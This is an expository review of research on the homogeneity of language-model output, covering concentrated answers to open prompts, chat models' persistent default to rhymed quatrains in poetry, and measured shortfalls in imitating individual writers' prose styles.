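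Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results using some of the original data and new answers from 15 models. They found that the answers were highly concentrated but did not form two clusters. They had Claude Fable 5 label what each metaphor compared time to in 2,150 answers from the original project. Rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, with many rarer comparisons making up the rest. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, which made it an unusually favourable example for showing concentration.

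Their objection to the similarity threshold matters more. *Artificial Hivemind* compares its scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which average only 0.1 to 0.2, and any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The stricter comparison therefore still shows some convergence, but much less than the original baseline suggested.

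Schaeffer and colleagues also replicated the high similarity within single models, getting an average of 0.805 from their newer set of models, close to the original result. The claim that only changes in training can fix the problem does not hold up, because it relied on the failure of min-p. That failure is not evidence about other methods, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no good evidence that min-p increases diversity at all. Rewording the request did raise their embedding-based diversity scores, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

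These similarity scores reflect very little about style. Answers by the same model to different requests had a median similarity of 0.111, against 0.109 for answers by different models, so the embedding barely distinguished between models. *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore evidence about shared ideas rather than a shared writing style.

It also has no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps most would if asked for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

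### One-word answers

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) includes a human baseline and needs no similarity scores, because one-word answers either match or don't. The latest version, from October 2026, covers 105 models and 96 requests such as "Name a tree." Parikh put each request to nearly every model eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to the tree request. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. When asked simply to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

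Word frequency does not explain why the models gave the same answers so often. If they had drawn from those answers in proportion to how common the words are in English, the top answer would have averaged 12%, but it averaged 63%. Models also tended to agree when they didn't give the top answer. For instance, when a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time.

Psychologists have long recorded which examples of a category people think of first, so Parikh had human figures for 20 of the categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. Only 31% of people named oak first. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Counting eight answers per model could distort this comparison, but when each model had one vote, the figures were still 75% for models and 34% for people in the 14 categories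 with full human data. The comparison is still imperfect because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and they were asked to list as many examples as they could. Countries were one of the two exceptions, where 66% of the students named the United States first, while the models' answers were spread over Japan, France and others.

The census also scores each model by how unusual its answers are. If p is the share of other models' answers that match a given answer, the score is roughly −log₂ p, in bits, so a match with half of them scores 1 and a match with one in eight scores 3. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, at 5.30. Among recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.24, Claude Opus 5.5 1.35 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 1.98. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional over successive releases, while several of the Claude 5 models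 became less so. Of 25 models that allow users to turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with reasoning on.

DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score in the census. Parikh attributes the gap to training after the base model. Most of the gap reflects how widely V3.2 samples. It narrowed when the temperature was set to 0, with scores of 1.48 and 2.03.

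## What happens when chat models are asked for other kinds of poetry?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its skill at rhyme surprised people who knew the earlier GPT-3 models. Those had rhymed a little, but unconvincingly, while ChatGPT could rhyme correctly for stanza after stanza. Its limits became clear only over many poems. Nearly all used end-rhymed quatrains (four-line stanzas) with lines of very even length, and they often ended cheerfully. Users had trouble getting other kinds of poems, even when they gave explicit instructions, supplied sample poems or wrote the opening themselves.

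### Did raters teach ChatGPT to rhyme?

An early hypothesis is that chat models habitually rhyme because of preference training. Any literate English speaker can tell whether a poem rhymes, but free verse, which has no regular metre or rhyme, is harder to judge and less popular. If some of the answers that raters compared were poems, the raters would therefore tend to choose the rhymed ones. The reward model would learn to score rhyme highly, and the chat model, trained to raise its score, would rhyme whenever someone asked for a poem. It would get no extra reward for occasionally writing another kind of poem.

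The hypothesis would also explain why the verse is so regular. Language models process tokens, not sounds, and tokens contain little information about which words rhyme. A model can still memorise many rhyming pairs from its training text. If it keeps to short, regular stanzas and chooses all the words itself, it can always use a pair it has memorised, so it will seem better at rhyming than it is.

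*Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition* (2026) gives some support to this idea about memorised rhymes. It tested whether language models could find the rhymes in existing poems in seven languages. In every language they did worse than rhymeTagger, a specialised program. Occasionally a model imposed a common rhyme scheme on a poem that had a different one. It treated a ballad as rhyming couplets, for instance, and so paired words that don't rhyme. We would expect this error if the model had learned the usual rhyme patterns better than the sounds of words, although finding rhymes is a different task from writing them.

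The claim about raters is harder to check and remains a hypothesis. A direct test would count the rhymed poems among the answers that raters accepted and rejected, but OpenAI has not published the raters' comparisons.

### Seventeen poems by Whitman

If rhyme is only a default, enough examples of unrhymed verse should override it. *Bits of Grass* tested this in 2023 on GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5-turbo (then the model behind ChatGPT) and GPT-4, all of which OpenAI has since replaced. Each model wrote 300 poems from a prompt that asked for a poem in the style of Walt Whitman and gave a summary of its content. GPT-4 then wrote 300 more from a prompt that filled its 8,192-token limit with 17 of Whitman's poems. Each poem followed its summary, and the prompt ended with a new summary for GPT-4 to turn into a poem.

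Only about 25% of the poems from the 17-poem prompt left the rhymed, regular style and looked like Whitman's on the surface. Removing the instruction, so that the prompt contained only examples, did not help.

They then trained classifiers to distinguish the imitations from Whitman's own poems, and tested each classifier on 100 imitations and 100 originals, so guessing would score 50%.

| Source of the imitations | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy |
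|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 200 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no examples | 200 | 100% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 200 | 100% |
| GPT-4, 17 poems in the prompt | 199 | 99.5% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on Whitman | 123 | 61.5% |

Rhyme alone can't account for the result with 17 poems, because the classifier made only one mistake even though about a quarter of those imitations had dropped the rhymed style. It must have relied on other differences too, but nobody knows which, and they may include trivial ones such as layout. Low accuracy also means only that the imitations resemble the originals, not that they are good poems. In the one published sample from the fine-tuned GPT-3, the long lines and piled-up phrases recall Whitman, but the text soon stops making sense.

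GPT-4 had encountered Whitman's poetry, so unfamiliarity does not explain its failure. When asked for the text of ten of his poems, it reproduced five with more than 90% similarity, averaged over five attempts. GPT-3.5-turbo also reproduced five. The older GPT-3.5 never produced even a fragment, so unfamiliarity could explain that model's failure.

The choice of subjects may have made the task harder. The summaries described poems by William Ernest Henley and Christina Rossetti, not Whitman, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4 did better with subjects Whitman had written about. But the fine-tuned GPT-3 received the same summaries, so the subjects alone don't explain why its imitations were so much closer. One of GPT-4's poems opens with a line that sounds like Whitman, "I sing the song of the sailor", but then loosely rhymes "seas" with "free" and "anchored" with "lingered".

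### The default across 24 forms

Whitman is one poet, and a model might handle a named form better than a named author. Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without giving examples, for poems on about 40 subjects in 23 forms or styles, from haiku to prose poems, and also for simply "a poem". They compared the resulting 5,760 poems with 3,874 human entries from two large poetry websites, counting a human poem twice if it belonged to two forms.

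| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas that are quatrains | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Lines that rhyme | 29% | 64% | 65% |
| Poems with at least one rhyme | 65% | 90% | 90% |

These totals aren't directly comparable, because each form made up about 4% of the models' poems, while 22% of the human entries were sonnets and 12% were prose poems. Comparing results within a single form avoids this problem. Every aubade (a poem about dawn) and every pastoral from the models contained at least one rhyme, though neither form requires rhyme.

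The models could follow some formal rules very well. GPT-4's sonnets almost always had 14 lines, more consistently than the human ones. Some poets break this rule on purpose, as Bino Realuyo did in a 15-line poem whose last line contains the phrase "the fifteenth line of a sonnet".

Walsh and colleagues marked up 144 poems each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand and found a mainly iambic metre in almost 74% of GPT-3.5's poems but only about 53% of GPT-4's. They think GPT-4 had become better at avoiding regular metre in forms that don't use it, such as haiku and free verse. They found no similar improvement in rhyme. The vocabulary was also narrow, with "echo" or "whisper" appearing in 75% of GPT-4's poems.

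Walsh and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the prompt. In related experiments, the poems seemed to become more complex when the prompt named a particular author.

### Returning to rhyme after an instruction not to

A request for a pastoral doesn't forbid rhyme, so a rhymed pastoral still follows the prompt. *Cultural Collapse* (Heuser, 2025) examined more than 15,000 poems by nine models, including many from prompts that ruled out rhyme. Heuser used a program to compare the sounds at the ends of lines, and counted a poem as rhymed if at least 40% of its lines rhymed exactly. On human poems that experts had already classified, the program found 90% of the rhymed poems, and 88% of the poems it labelled as rhymed were correctly labelled.

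When the prompt did not mention rhyme, 93% to 99% of the models' poems rhymed. No period in Heuser's historical collection of English-language poems had a rate that high. The rate was between 84% and 91% for about three centuries, then fell to 70% in the late nineteenth century, 14% in the early twentieth and 4% among postwar poets.

When asked for unrhymed verse, the models still rhymed 53% of the time on average. Heuser calls this "formal stuckness", meaning that a model keeps returning to a familiar form even when the user asks for something else.

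The average combines two kinds of failure. Five of the eight prompts for unrhymed verse explicitly ruled out rhyme. The other three asked for free verse, blank verse or the style of Walt Whitman, so a model had to know that these don't rhyme. Every model except ChatGPT tended to rhyme when asked for blank verse, which may mean that they didn't recognise the term, but ChatGPT rhymed more than those models did when asked for Whitman's style.

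Heuser also describes the models as gradually drifting back to rhyme, but the figures can't show this because they count whole poems that rhyme. If the models drifted within poems, the rate of rhyme would rise from the first lines to the last. In Davis's conversation about breakfast poems, ChatGPT did go back to rhyming after each correction, but that is a single case.

In another experiment, Heuser let the models infer the form from a sample. He gave them the first five lines of a human poem and its total number of lines, and asked them to finish it from memory or, if they couldn't, to imitate its style and theme. He then removed completions that matched the original text, which left 8,571. The models rhymed less when continuing modern poems than older ones, but still more than the poets had.

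The table compares the two experiments. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between the models' rhyme rate and that of real postwar poets, divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Models | Rhymed when asked for unrhymed verse | Excess rhyme when continuing postwar poems (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 88% | – |
| OLMo 2 | 83% | 0.84 |
| Claude | 50% | 1.46 |
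| ChatGPT | 36% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 31% | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 25% | 0.98 |

The models rank differently in the two columns. Llama 3.1 was the best at following a request for unrhymed verse but had the second-largest excess when it had to infer the style from five lines. Following an instruction and inferring a style from a sample therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

Claude's results are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis about raters. Anthropic trained early versions of Claude partly on another model's judgements, guided by a list of written principles, and there is no obvious reason why such principles would favour rhyme. Early users reported that Claude wrote more varied verse than ChatGPT. In Heuser's tests, however, the Claude models rhymed in half the poems that should not have rhymed, and they had the largest excess of rhyme in the completion task. The hypothesis could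 still be right if these later models also learned from human raters, or if the judging model favoured rhyme as well.

### Post-training or the training text?

Heuser repeated the completion task with the base version of Llama 3.1. When continuing postwar poems, the base model rhymed about 10% of the time and the instruction-tuned version about 60%. The two share the same pretraining, so most of the excess rhyme must come from post-training, though the comparison can't identify which stage is responsible. The gap is also good evidence of steerability loss, because both versions saw the same kind of opening lines and the base model was much better at continuing in the same style. Rhyme rate does not measure the quality of the poems.

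Heuser found little support for the simpler explanation that the training text contains too many rhymed poems. Heuser searched for known poems in the public training data for OLMo 2 and tested whether the closed models could recite them. The poems found in the OLMo 2 data did not rhyme notably more than those that were missing, and the poems the closed models could recite rhymed less than those they could not.

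Heuser's check covered only published poems. *Do LLMs normalise or idealise* (Rettberg, 2026) reports an objection from Marianne Gunderson, who studies fan fiction, that the web is full of amateur poems, which the check would miss and which may well rhyme more often than literary ones. The base model's results partly answer this objection, because the model had presumably been trained on the same amateur verse and still rarely rhymed when continuing a modern poem. But its prompt contained five lines of modern verse, which indicated what kind of poem to write. Amateur poetry could still influence what a model writes when the whole prompt is "Write a poem".

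Rettberg also suspects the raters, whom she pictures as tired, underpaid people with no special knowledge of poetry. She reaches the same hypothesis from literary studies and offers no new measurements. She writes that she can't immediately think of a good way to study how their feedback affects rhyme and metre.

### What has improved

Chat models have become good at fixed forms. In *POEMetric*, Li, Wang and Wilkinson (2026) tested 30 models on sonnets, ballads, villanelles and four other forms. They asked every model to write a poem with the same form, metre, rhyme scheme and theme as each of 203 human poems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the main judge, and gave its own poems 4.99 out of 5 for keeping to the theme and 4.26 for form. A model judging its own work may be biased, but human experts also placed Gemini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top for form.

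Scores were lower on a stricter test, in which a program written by Li and colleagues checked metre and rhyme. Gemini's accuracy was only 0.50, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.47. The human poems had an advantage because the researchers had discarded those that did not follow a regular pattern. The weaker models' errors resemble the older problem on a small scale. When asked for a ballad in which only the second and fourth lines rhyme, some also rhymed the first and third, because they usually wrote ballads that way.

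The models did much worse on idiosyncrasy, the researchers' term for whether a poem shows personal characteristics of its author. Gemini gave the human poems 3.95 and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, only 2.17. For overall quality the scores were 4.22 and 3.20. Gemini recited or identified the poet's style in 80 of the 203 human poems, which may have raised the human poems' scores. Seven experts rated a smaller set of 58 poems and recognised only one of the 13 written by people. Their scores were lower for both people and models, with human poems getting 3.46 for quality and the best model 2.40.

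*POEMetric* leaves out free verse because it is harder to score, and its newest models date from 2025. *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, a much larger study described by Wilkowski (2026) in *Homogenizację wytworów modeli językowych dobrze bada się na poezji*, includes free verse. In that study, 16 open models wrote more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 themes. The researchers generated over 70,000 differently worded prompts so that a repeated template would not make the poems alike.

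The models were told to return only the text of the poem, without a title, but more than a fifth of the poems had one anyway. For Mistral's models, the figure was over 70%. Leaving out a title takes no skill and doesn't involve any poet's style, so a model can evidently keep to a default even when the alternative is easier.

### Imitating particular poets

Few recent experiments give a model samples of a poet's work, as *Bits of Grass* did. Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) did so in *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*. They collected 1,513 poems by 11 poets, many from social media and personal archives, and had GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B each write the same number. Every prompt contained two poems by one of the poets and a theme such as grief or wonder.

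The imitations drew on a much smaller vocabulary than the originals. The counts leave out very common words such as "the".

| | Total words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Human poets | 105,077 | 13,574 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 122,180 | 8,480 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 144,904 | 6,818 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 164,209 | 5,868 |

The gap is more striking because the models produced more text, and a longer body of text normally contains more different words. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the models wrote on only 20 themes and informal spellings such as "love u" add to the human count. A small vocabulary also does not mean that a model repeated whole phrases. By the published counts, GPT-OSS-120B had about as many different three-word sequences for its length as the human poets did. Still, some images recurred even across models, and clocks were particularly common in the poems of both GPT-OSS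 and Qwen.

*POEMetric* seems to contradict this, since several models there used a more varied vocabulary than the human poets. The results probably differ because the studies measured variety differently. Li and colleagues measured it within each poem and averaged the results, while Biswas and colleagues pooled all the poems from each source. A model that avoids repeating words within a poem but reuses the same words across poems would look varied by the first method and narrow by the second. The studies also used different models and kinds of verse, so this is only a likely explanation.

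Vocabulary is also only one part of style, and these counts don't show whether an imitation resembled its own author more than the other ten. Ma, Yao and Haensch (2025) address that question more directly in *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry*. Six small open models wrote 15,000 Tang-style poems from prompts that each named one of five poets, including Li Bai and Du Fu. The poems for different poets had very similar embeddings. But these embeddings mainly reflect meaning, so the imitations may have differed more in style than the similarity suggests.

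Rhymed quatrains are not the default in every language. *Creating a digital poet* (2026) describes seven months of coaching a model, through prompts alone, to write poetry in Hebrew. The model produced coherent free verse in the style of contemporary poets such as Nathan Zach, but the researchers could not teach it consistent rhyme and metre. This is almost the reverse of ChatGPT's problem in English. The researchers suggest that models can't plan far enough ahead to rhyme because they predict one word at a time. That doesn't fully explain the failure, since ChatGPT also predicts one token at a time and rhymes fluently in English.

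According to *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), Korean poems written by models have more uniform line lengths than those written by people, and use a smaller range of grammatical endings from line to line.

Biswas and colleagues and *Lazy Poets* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so it is an open question whether the strongest models of late 2026 can write convincing free verse in a named poet's style.

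### Readers who like the poems

Many readers enjoy what chat models write by default. *Phun-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which non-specialist readers rated GPT-3.5's poems higher than human poems in some respects, such as rhythm. Porter and Machery concluded that these readers could not tell the machine's poems from the human ones.

This is good evidence that the default style appeals to ordinary readers. It also makes the hypothesis about raters more plausible, since people who like an even rhythm would probably reward it when comparing answers. But the readers didn't compare rhymed and unrhymed versions of the same poem, so their ratings can't isolate the effect of rhyme.

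Mode collapse is rarely visible in a single poem, so the ratings are not evidence against it. They also don't show that a model can imitate a particular poet, because a poem can be pleasant and pass for human work without sounding anything like Whitman.

The experts in *POEMetric* preferred the human poems by a wide margin, even though the models they judged were newer than GPT-3.5. Their expertise is one likely reason the two studies' results differ, but the studies also used different poems and asked different questions. Using a language model as the judge would not resolve the disagreement, because Ma and colleagues found that models gave high marks to machine-written Tang poems that broke the strict rules of the form, while human experts judged those poems differently.

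## How well do chat models imitate a writer's prose from samples?

To imitate most people, a chat model has to work from samples in the prompt, because they have published too little for it to rely on memorised text, as it might for Whitman or Hemingway.

### Four hundred everyday authors

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of imitation in 2025 with about 40,000 texts by 400 people: 150 Enron employees writing emails, 100 bloggers, 100 Reddit users and 50 Reuters journalists. GPT-4.1 summarised the content of each text. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, then tried to recreate each text from its summary. Their prompt also contained five other randomly chosen texts by the same author and an instruction to make the result indistinguishable from that author's work. As a baseline, four of the models wrote from the summary alone, with no request to imitate anyone.

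One of the four evaluators, an authorship verification model, compared each imitation with the original text that the summary was based on. On pairs of human texts, it was right 88% to 91% of the time. The table gives the range across models of how often it attributed their imitations to the author.

| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Email | 85–86% | 96–97% |
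| Reddit | 49–57% | 50–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with informal writing. The baseline, in which the models saw no writing samples, weakens the claim about structured genres. News articles passed 93% of the time in that baseline, and five samples added only two to four points. As with attribution, the likely reason is shared content, since each imitation retold the article it was compared with. Samples helped more with emails, adding about 11 points. They roughly doubled the pass rate for blogs, but about four in five blog imitations still failed.

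Top-five attribution accuracy rose more. For emails, it went from between 27% and 29% to between 56% and 62%, while random guessing among 150 authors would score about 3%. For blogs, it went from between 16% and 20% to between 38% and 44%. The samples changed what the models wrote, but some of the gain may not be stylistic, because a person's old emails also name their colleagues and projects.

The third evaluator, based on distance to each author's stylistic profile, almost reversed the ranking of genres. On a smaller set of texts, blog imitations were closer to the right author's profile than to other authors' 83% of the time, compared with 60% for news imitations. The authors' own texts scored 82% for blogs and 69% for news in the full test, so by this measure the blog imitations matched the bloggers' style about as well as their own writing did. There is no published baseline for texts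 written without samples, so some of that 83% may come from the summaries. Still, whether blogs seem especially hard to imitate depends on the evaluator.

GPTZero, the fourth evaluator, classified most of the imitations as machine-written. Samples helped here too, most of all with Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails. GPTZero classified 54% of them as human-written when the prompt included samples and 2% when it did not.

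### More samples, or better ones

Wang and colleagues tested models with two, four, six, eight and ten samples, with each larger set containing the smaller ones, and the results on all four measures hardly changed. Two samples may already supply most of what the models can use, or the models' default style may limit how much any number of samples can change their output.

They also tried choosing the five samples to match the target text in topic or in length. In a third condition, the samples were random but the prompt also supplied the target's opening, up to 50 words, for the model to continue. The results below are averages over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

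| Samples in the prompt | Email: author in top five | Email: closer to author's profile | Reddit: classified as human | Reddit: closer to author's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69% | 72% | 11% | 72% |
| Same topic | 36% | 70% | 13% | 69% |
| Similar length | 71% | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| Random, plus opening words | 61% | 68% | 22% | 68% |

No choice of samples was best overall. Using samples on the same topic nearly halved the rate at which imitated emails were attributed to the intended author. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples shows the model less of the author's range. But the profile score hardly changed, so the style of the imitations probably did not get that much worse. Matching length helped Reddit posts pass as human, for no obvious reason, but moved them away from their authors' profiles. Supplying the opening words raised the share that passed as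 human in all four genres, even though the detector was given only the model's continuation. It did not consistently improve the other measures.

The design has other limits. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so each model always took its most probable next token. That makes the results easy to reproduce, but a user who generates several drafts and keeps the best might do better. The summaries are meant to remove the author's wording, but they must also remove asides and odd details, and a blogger's style may depend largely on what they choose to mention. No human readers judged the results, although other researchers have asked experts to compare prompted imitations with those of fine-tuned models. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

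### Newer models and unknown reviewers

In 2026, Gupta and Ishihara tested later models on imitating Amazon reviewers. To make the task easier, they chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style out of 2,144. Each prompt contained three reviews by one person and a request for a review of a different kind of product. The simple prompt had minimal instructions, while the detailed one had an explanation of which features of style to imitate and a rule against copying.

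Success in the table means passing their verification test on style embeddings. For comparison, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people.

| Model | Mean distance from samples (simple prompt) | Success, simple prompt | Success, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2% | 3% |
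| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0% | 0% |

Five of the six models wrote reviews that were, on average, less similar to the target reviewer's than a randomly chosen stranger's reviews were.

Gemini is the exception, but its copying from the samples probably explains most of the difference. For example, where a reviewer regretted buying "the Proctor-Silex", Gemini reproduced the sentence but replaced the name with "the off-brand torture device". The detailed prompt banned copying, but this only slightly reduced the number of exact matches, to 690.

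A good imitation should still repeat some of the writer's habitual phrases, because they are part of the writer's style. The reviewers reused their favourite phrases from one review to the next, and most of the other models echoed those phrases less often than the reviewers did.

Reviewers with a more consistent style were easier to imitate. The rank correlation between how much a person's reviews varied and how far the imitations were from them was 0.66 for Gemini and 0.51 for Claude. Part of this correlation probably comes from the measure itself, because a text cannot be close to all of a person's samples if the samples are far from one another. Having an unusual style did not reliably make a reviewer easier or harder to imitate. The test used only the most consistent reviewers, so success rates for ordinary users may be even lower.

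*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found a similar gap with 50 bloggers and the open model Qwen 3 32B. On its similarity scale, where higher is better, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626. Qwen's posts scored 0.484 against the target blogger when the model had only a summary, 0.508 when it also had five of the blogger's posts, and 0.502 when a written description of the blogger's style replaced those posts. In a smaller test with GLM-4, from another developer, every method also scored below the similarity between different bloggers.

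The same measure usually separated Qwen's imitations of different bloggers, with an AUC of 0.918 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of this separation may reflect subject matter, since the summaries came from each blogger's own posts. But the result suggests that the model adjusts its style for each author while staying within a narrow range of its own, far from human writing.

These two studies are not fully independent, because both use versions of the same Reddit-trained embedding model, LUAR. If LUAR places machine-written text far from all human text because of a trivial difference, such as punctuation, both studies would understate how well chat models imitate a writer.

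Sawant's results also show why a language model is a poor judge of imitation. GLM-4 compared texts with a genuine post and judged whether the same person could have written both. It accepted 31% of the imitations based on five samples and 30% of the blogger's own posts. When the prompt described the task with the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, GLM-4 accepted 50% of the texts that Qwen wrote without any samples, up from 22% and higher than the rate for imitations based on five samples.

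Another way to control for content is to hold it constant. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite one source text in the style of many authors, so differences in subject could not explain differences in the imitations' scores. The imitations did not evade the verification methods.

At least one study reports success. Gupta and Ishihara cite 2025 work by Alperin and colleagues in which open models impersonated authors with a success rate of up to 78%. But those were more elaborate attacks on verification systems, and a text that fools such a system may not sound like the author to a reader. The newest models in any of these tests date from late 2025, so current ones may do better.

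### Hemingway and Mary Shelley

Famous authors might be easier to imitate because the model has already seen their books. Mikros (2025), in *Beyond the surface*, had GPT-4o write 45 short fiction texts on nine themes that *The Old Man and the Sea* and *Frankenstein* both explore, such as isolation and guilt. For each theme, GPT-4o wrote one text in its own style, two in Hemingway's and two in Shelley's. In each pair, the prompt for the first text gave only the author's name, and the prompt for the second included a 15,000-word excerpt from the author's book.

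In the table, vocabulary variety is the number of different words per hundred, measured over stretches of 1,000 words.

| Text | Words per sentence | Letters per word | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no author named | 15.0 | 4.72 | 44.0 |
| Hemingway, name only | 13.5 | 4.49 | 47.8 |
| Hemingway, with excerpt | 13.0 | 4.29 | 42.7 |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 14.2 | 3.84 | 34.6 |
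| Shelley, name only | 17.7 | 4.71 | 45.6 |
| Shelley, with excerpt | 19.8 | 4.53 | 38.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 41.5 | 4.42 | 44.3 |

Mikros found Hemingway somewhat easier for GPT-4o to imitate than Shelley, and attributes this to Hemingway's simpler style. The first row suggests instead that GPT-4o had little to change, because its ordinary sentences were already close to Hemingway's in length. Shelley's were almost three times as long, and even with 15,000 words of *Frankenstein* in the prompt, GPT-4o closed less than a fifth of the gap. The excerpt also made its vocabulary less varied than Shelley's, when it had been about as varied without the excerpt.

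Other measures gave similar results. Judged by the 1,000 most frequent words, the two novels were closer to each other than either was to its imitations, despite being more than a century apart. Classifiers trained on four kinds of features also recognised passages from the originals almost perfectly. The classifier result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each author was represented by a single book and a classifier could have learned to recognise the book instead of the author's style.

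Comparing prompts that gave a writer's name with prompts that gave an excerpt offers some evidence on whether GPT-4o drew on memory or on the sample. In the Hemingway texts, the name alone, which can only work through memory, reduced the average word length from 4.72 letters to 4.49. The excerpt reduced it further, to 4.29, so the excerpt seems to have added something, though not necessarily as an example of style. Its prompt also told GPT-4o to study features such as sentence length, vocabulary and pacing, and the passage may have helped GPT-4o recall more of a book it already knew.

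A model that has memorized an author's work may still imitate the style poorly. GPT-4 could recite several of Whitman's poems but still rhymed when it imitated him. According to an article from HBKU, the university in Qatar where Mikros works, the pretraining text may also include more work by one of the two authors than the other. A cleaner test would use a distinctive author whose work was not in the model's training data. The studies of bloggers and reviewers come closer to this, but they use different measures, so we can't tell from them how much fame helps.

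### Finishing a human story

All these tests ask the model to start a new text. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues instead gave models the first 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of a human story and had them write the rest. Most of the stories (3,023) came from *The New Yorker* and averaged about 2,800 words, so a model typically had 1,100 to 2,500 words of the author's prose to work from.

Asking a model to continue a story is a stronger test of the default style than asking it to write like someone. The story already establishes the narrator, characters and tone, so the model does not have to recall the author or work out which features of separate samples matter. Models are also pretrained to continue text. If the writing still reverts to the default, unfamiliarity with the author's style is an unlikely explanation.

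Li and colleagues compared four versions of Olmo 3 32B: the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each wrote five continuations from every starting point, at a temperature of 1.2. The base model received only the story so far, while the others also received an instruction to keep the same tone, style and narrative voice. The table shows the style results for *The New Yorker*, with the original writers' endings for comparison. The last column repeats the variance calculation with eight sentences per continuation.

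| Version | Distance from human style (squared MMD) | Variance across stories (human = 1) | Variance, eight sentences each (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 | 6.03 | 2.50 |
| SFT | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The fully trained model's endings were about twice as far from human style as the base model's, and their style varied about half as much from story to story as the human endings did. The fully trained model's five continuations of the same opening also varied less than half as much as the base model's five, so the narrowing isn't only a result of comparing one model with hundreds of authors.

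The base model's sixfold variance is not a sign of good imitation. Its continuations averaged only 12 sentences, against 56 in the human endings, and short texts give noisier estimates of style, which is why its variance falls so far when every text counts for eight sentences. Its sentences also averaged about 41 words, compared with 16 in the human endings, so much of the variety may be run-on or badly punctuated text. The fully trained model lost less variance on measures that need no embedding model, such as comma rate and word length, where its variance was 0.73 of the human level.

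The instruction itself accounts for part of the change. In a control experiment, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instruction as plain text, without chat formatting. On *New Yorker* stories, this cut the model's variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70. (The control used a different set of matched stories, so its figures differ from those above.) The fully trained model's figure was 0.37. Most of the apparent fall therefore came from the instruction, and training roughly halved the remaining variance. The instruction had little effect on the base model's continuations of amateur stories. The control also didn't test whether chat formatting has a separate effect.

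Post-training changed more than the style of the endings. Human authors alternated between staying on a subject and jumping to another, while the fully trained model moved in more even steps. Sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41% of the human endings, 79% of the base model's and 21% of the fully trained model's, so post-training took the share from well above the human level to well below it. The instruction does not explain either result, since with it the base model's steps were no more even and its share of these sentences fell only to 69%.

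Li and colleagues ran the same test on 230 stories from writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site. The largest style difference between any two of the three sources was 0.61 in the human endings and 0.01 in the fully trained model's endings.

For the two amateur sources, though, the model's endings moved closer to human style with training. The distance fell from 0.088 to 0.018 for the workshop stories and from 0.024 to 0.018 for the self-published ones. The model probably writes in one manner whatever it is given, and that manner happens to resemble amateur fiction. A researcher who had tested only amateur fiction would have concluded that post-training improves imitation. Any test with a single kind of target could mislead in the same way.

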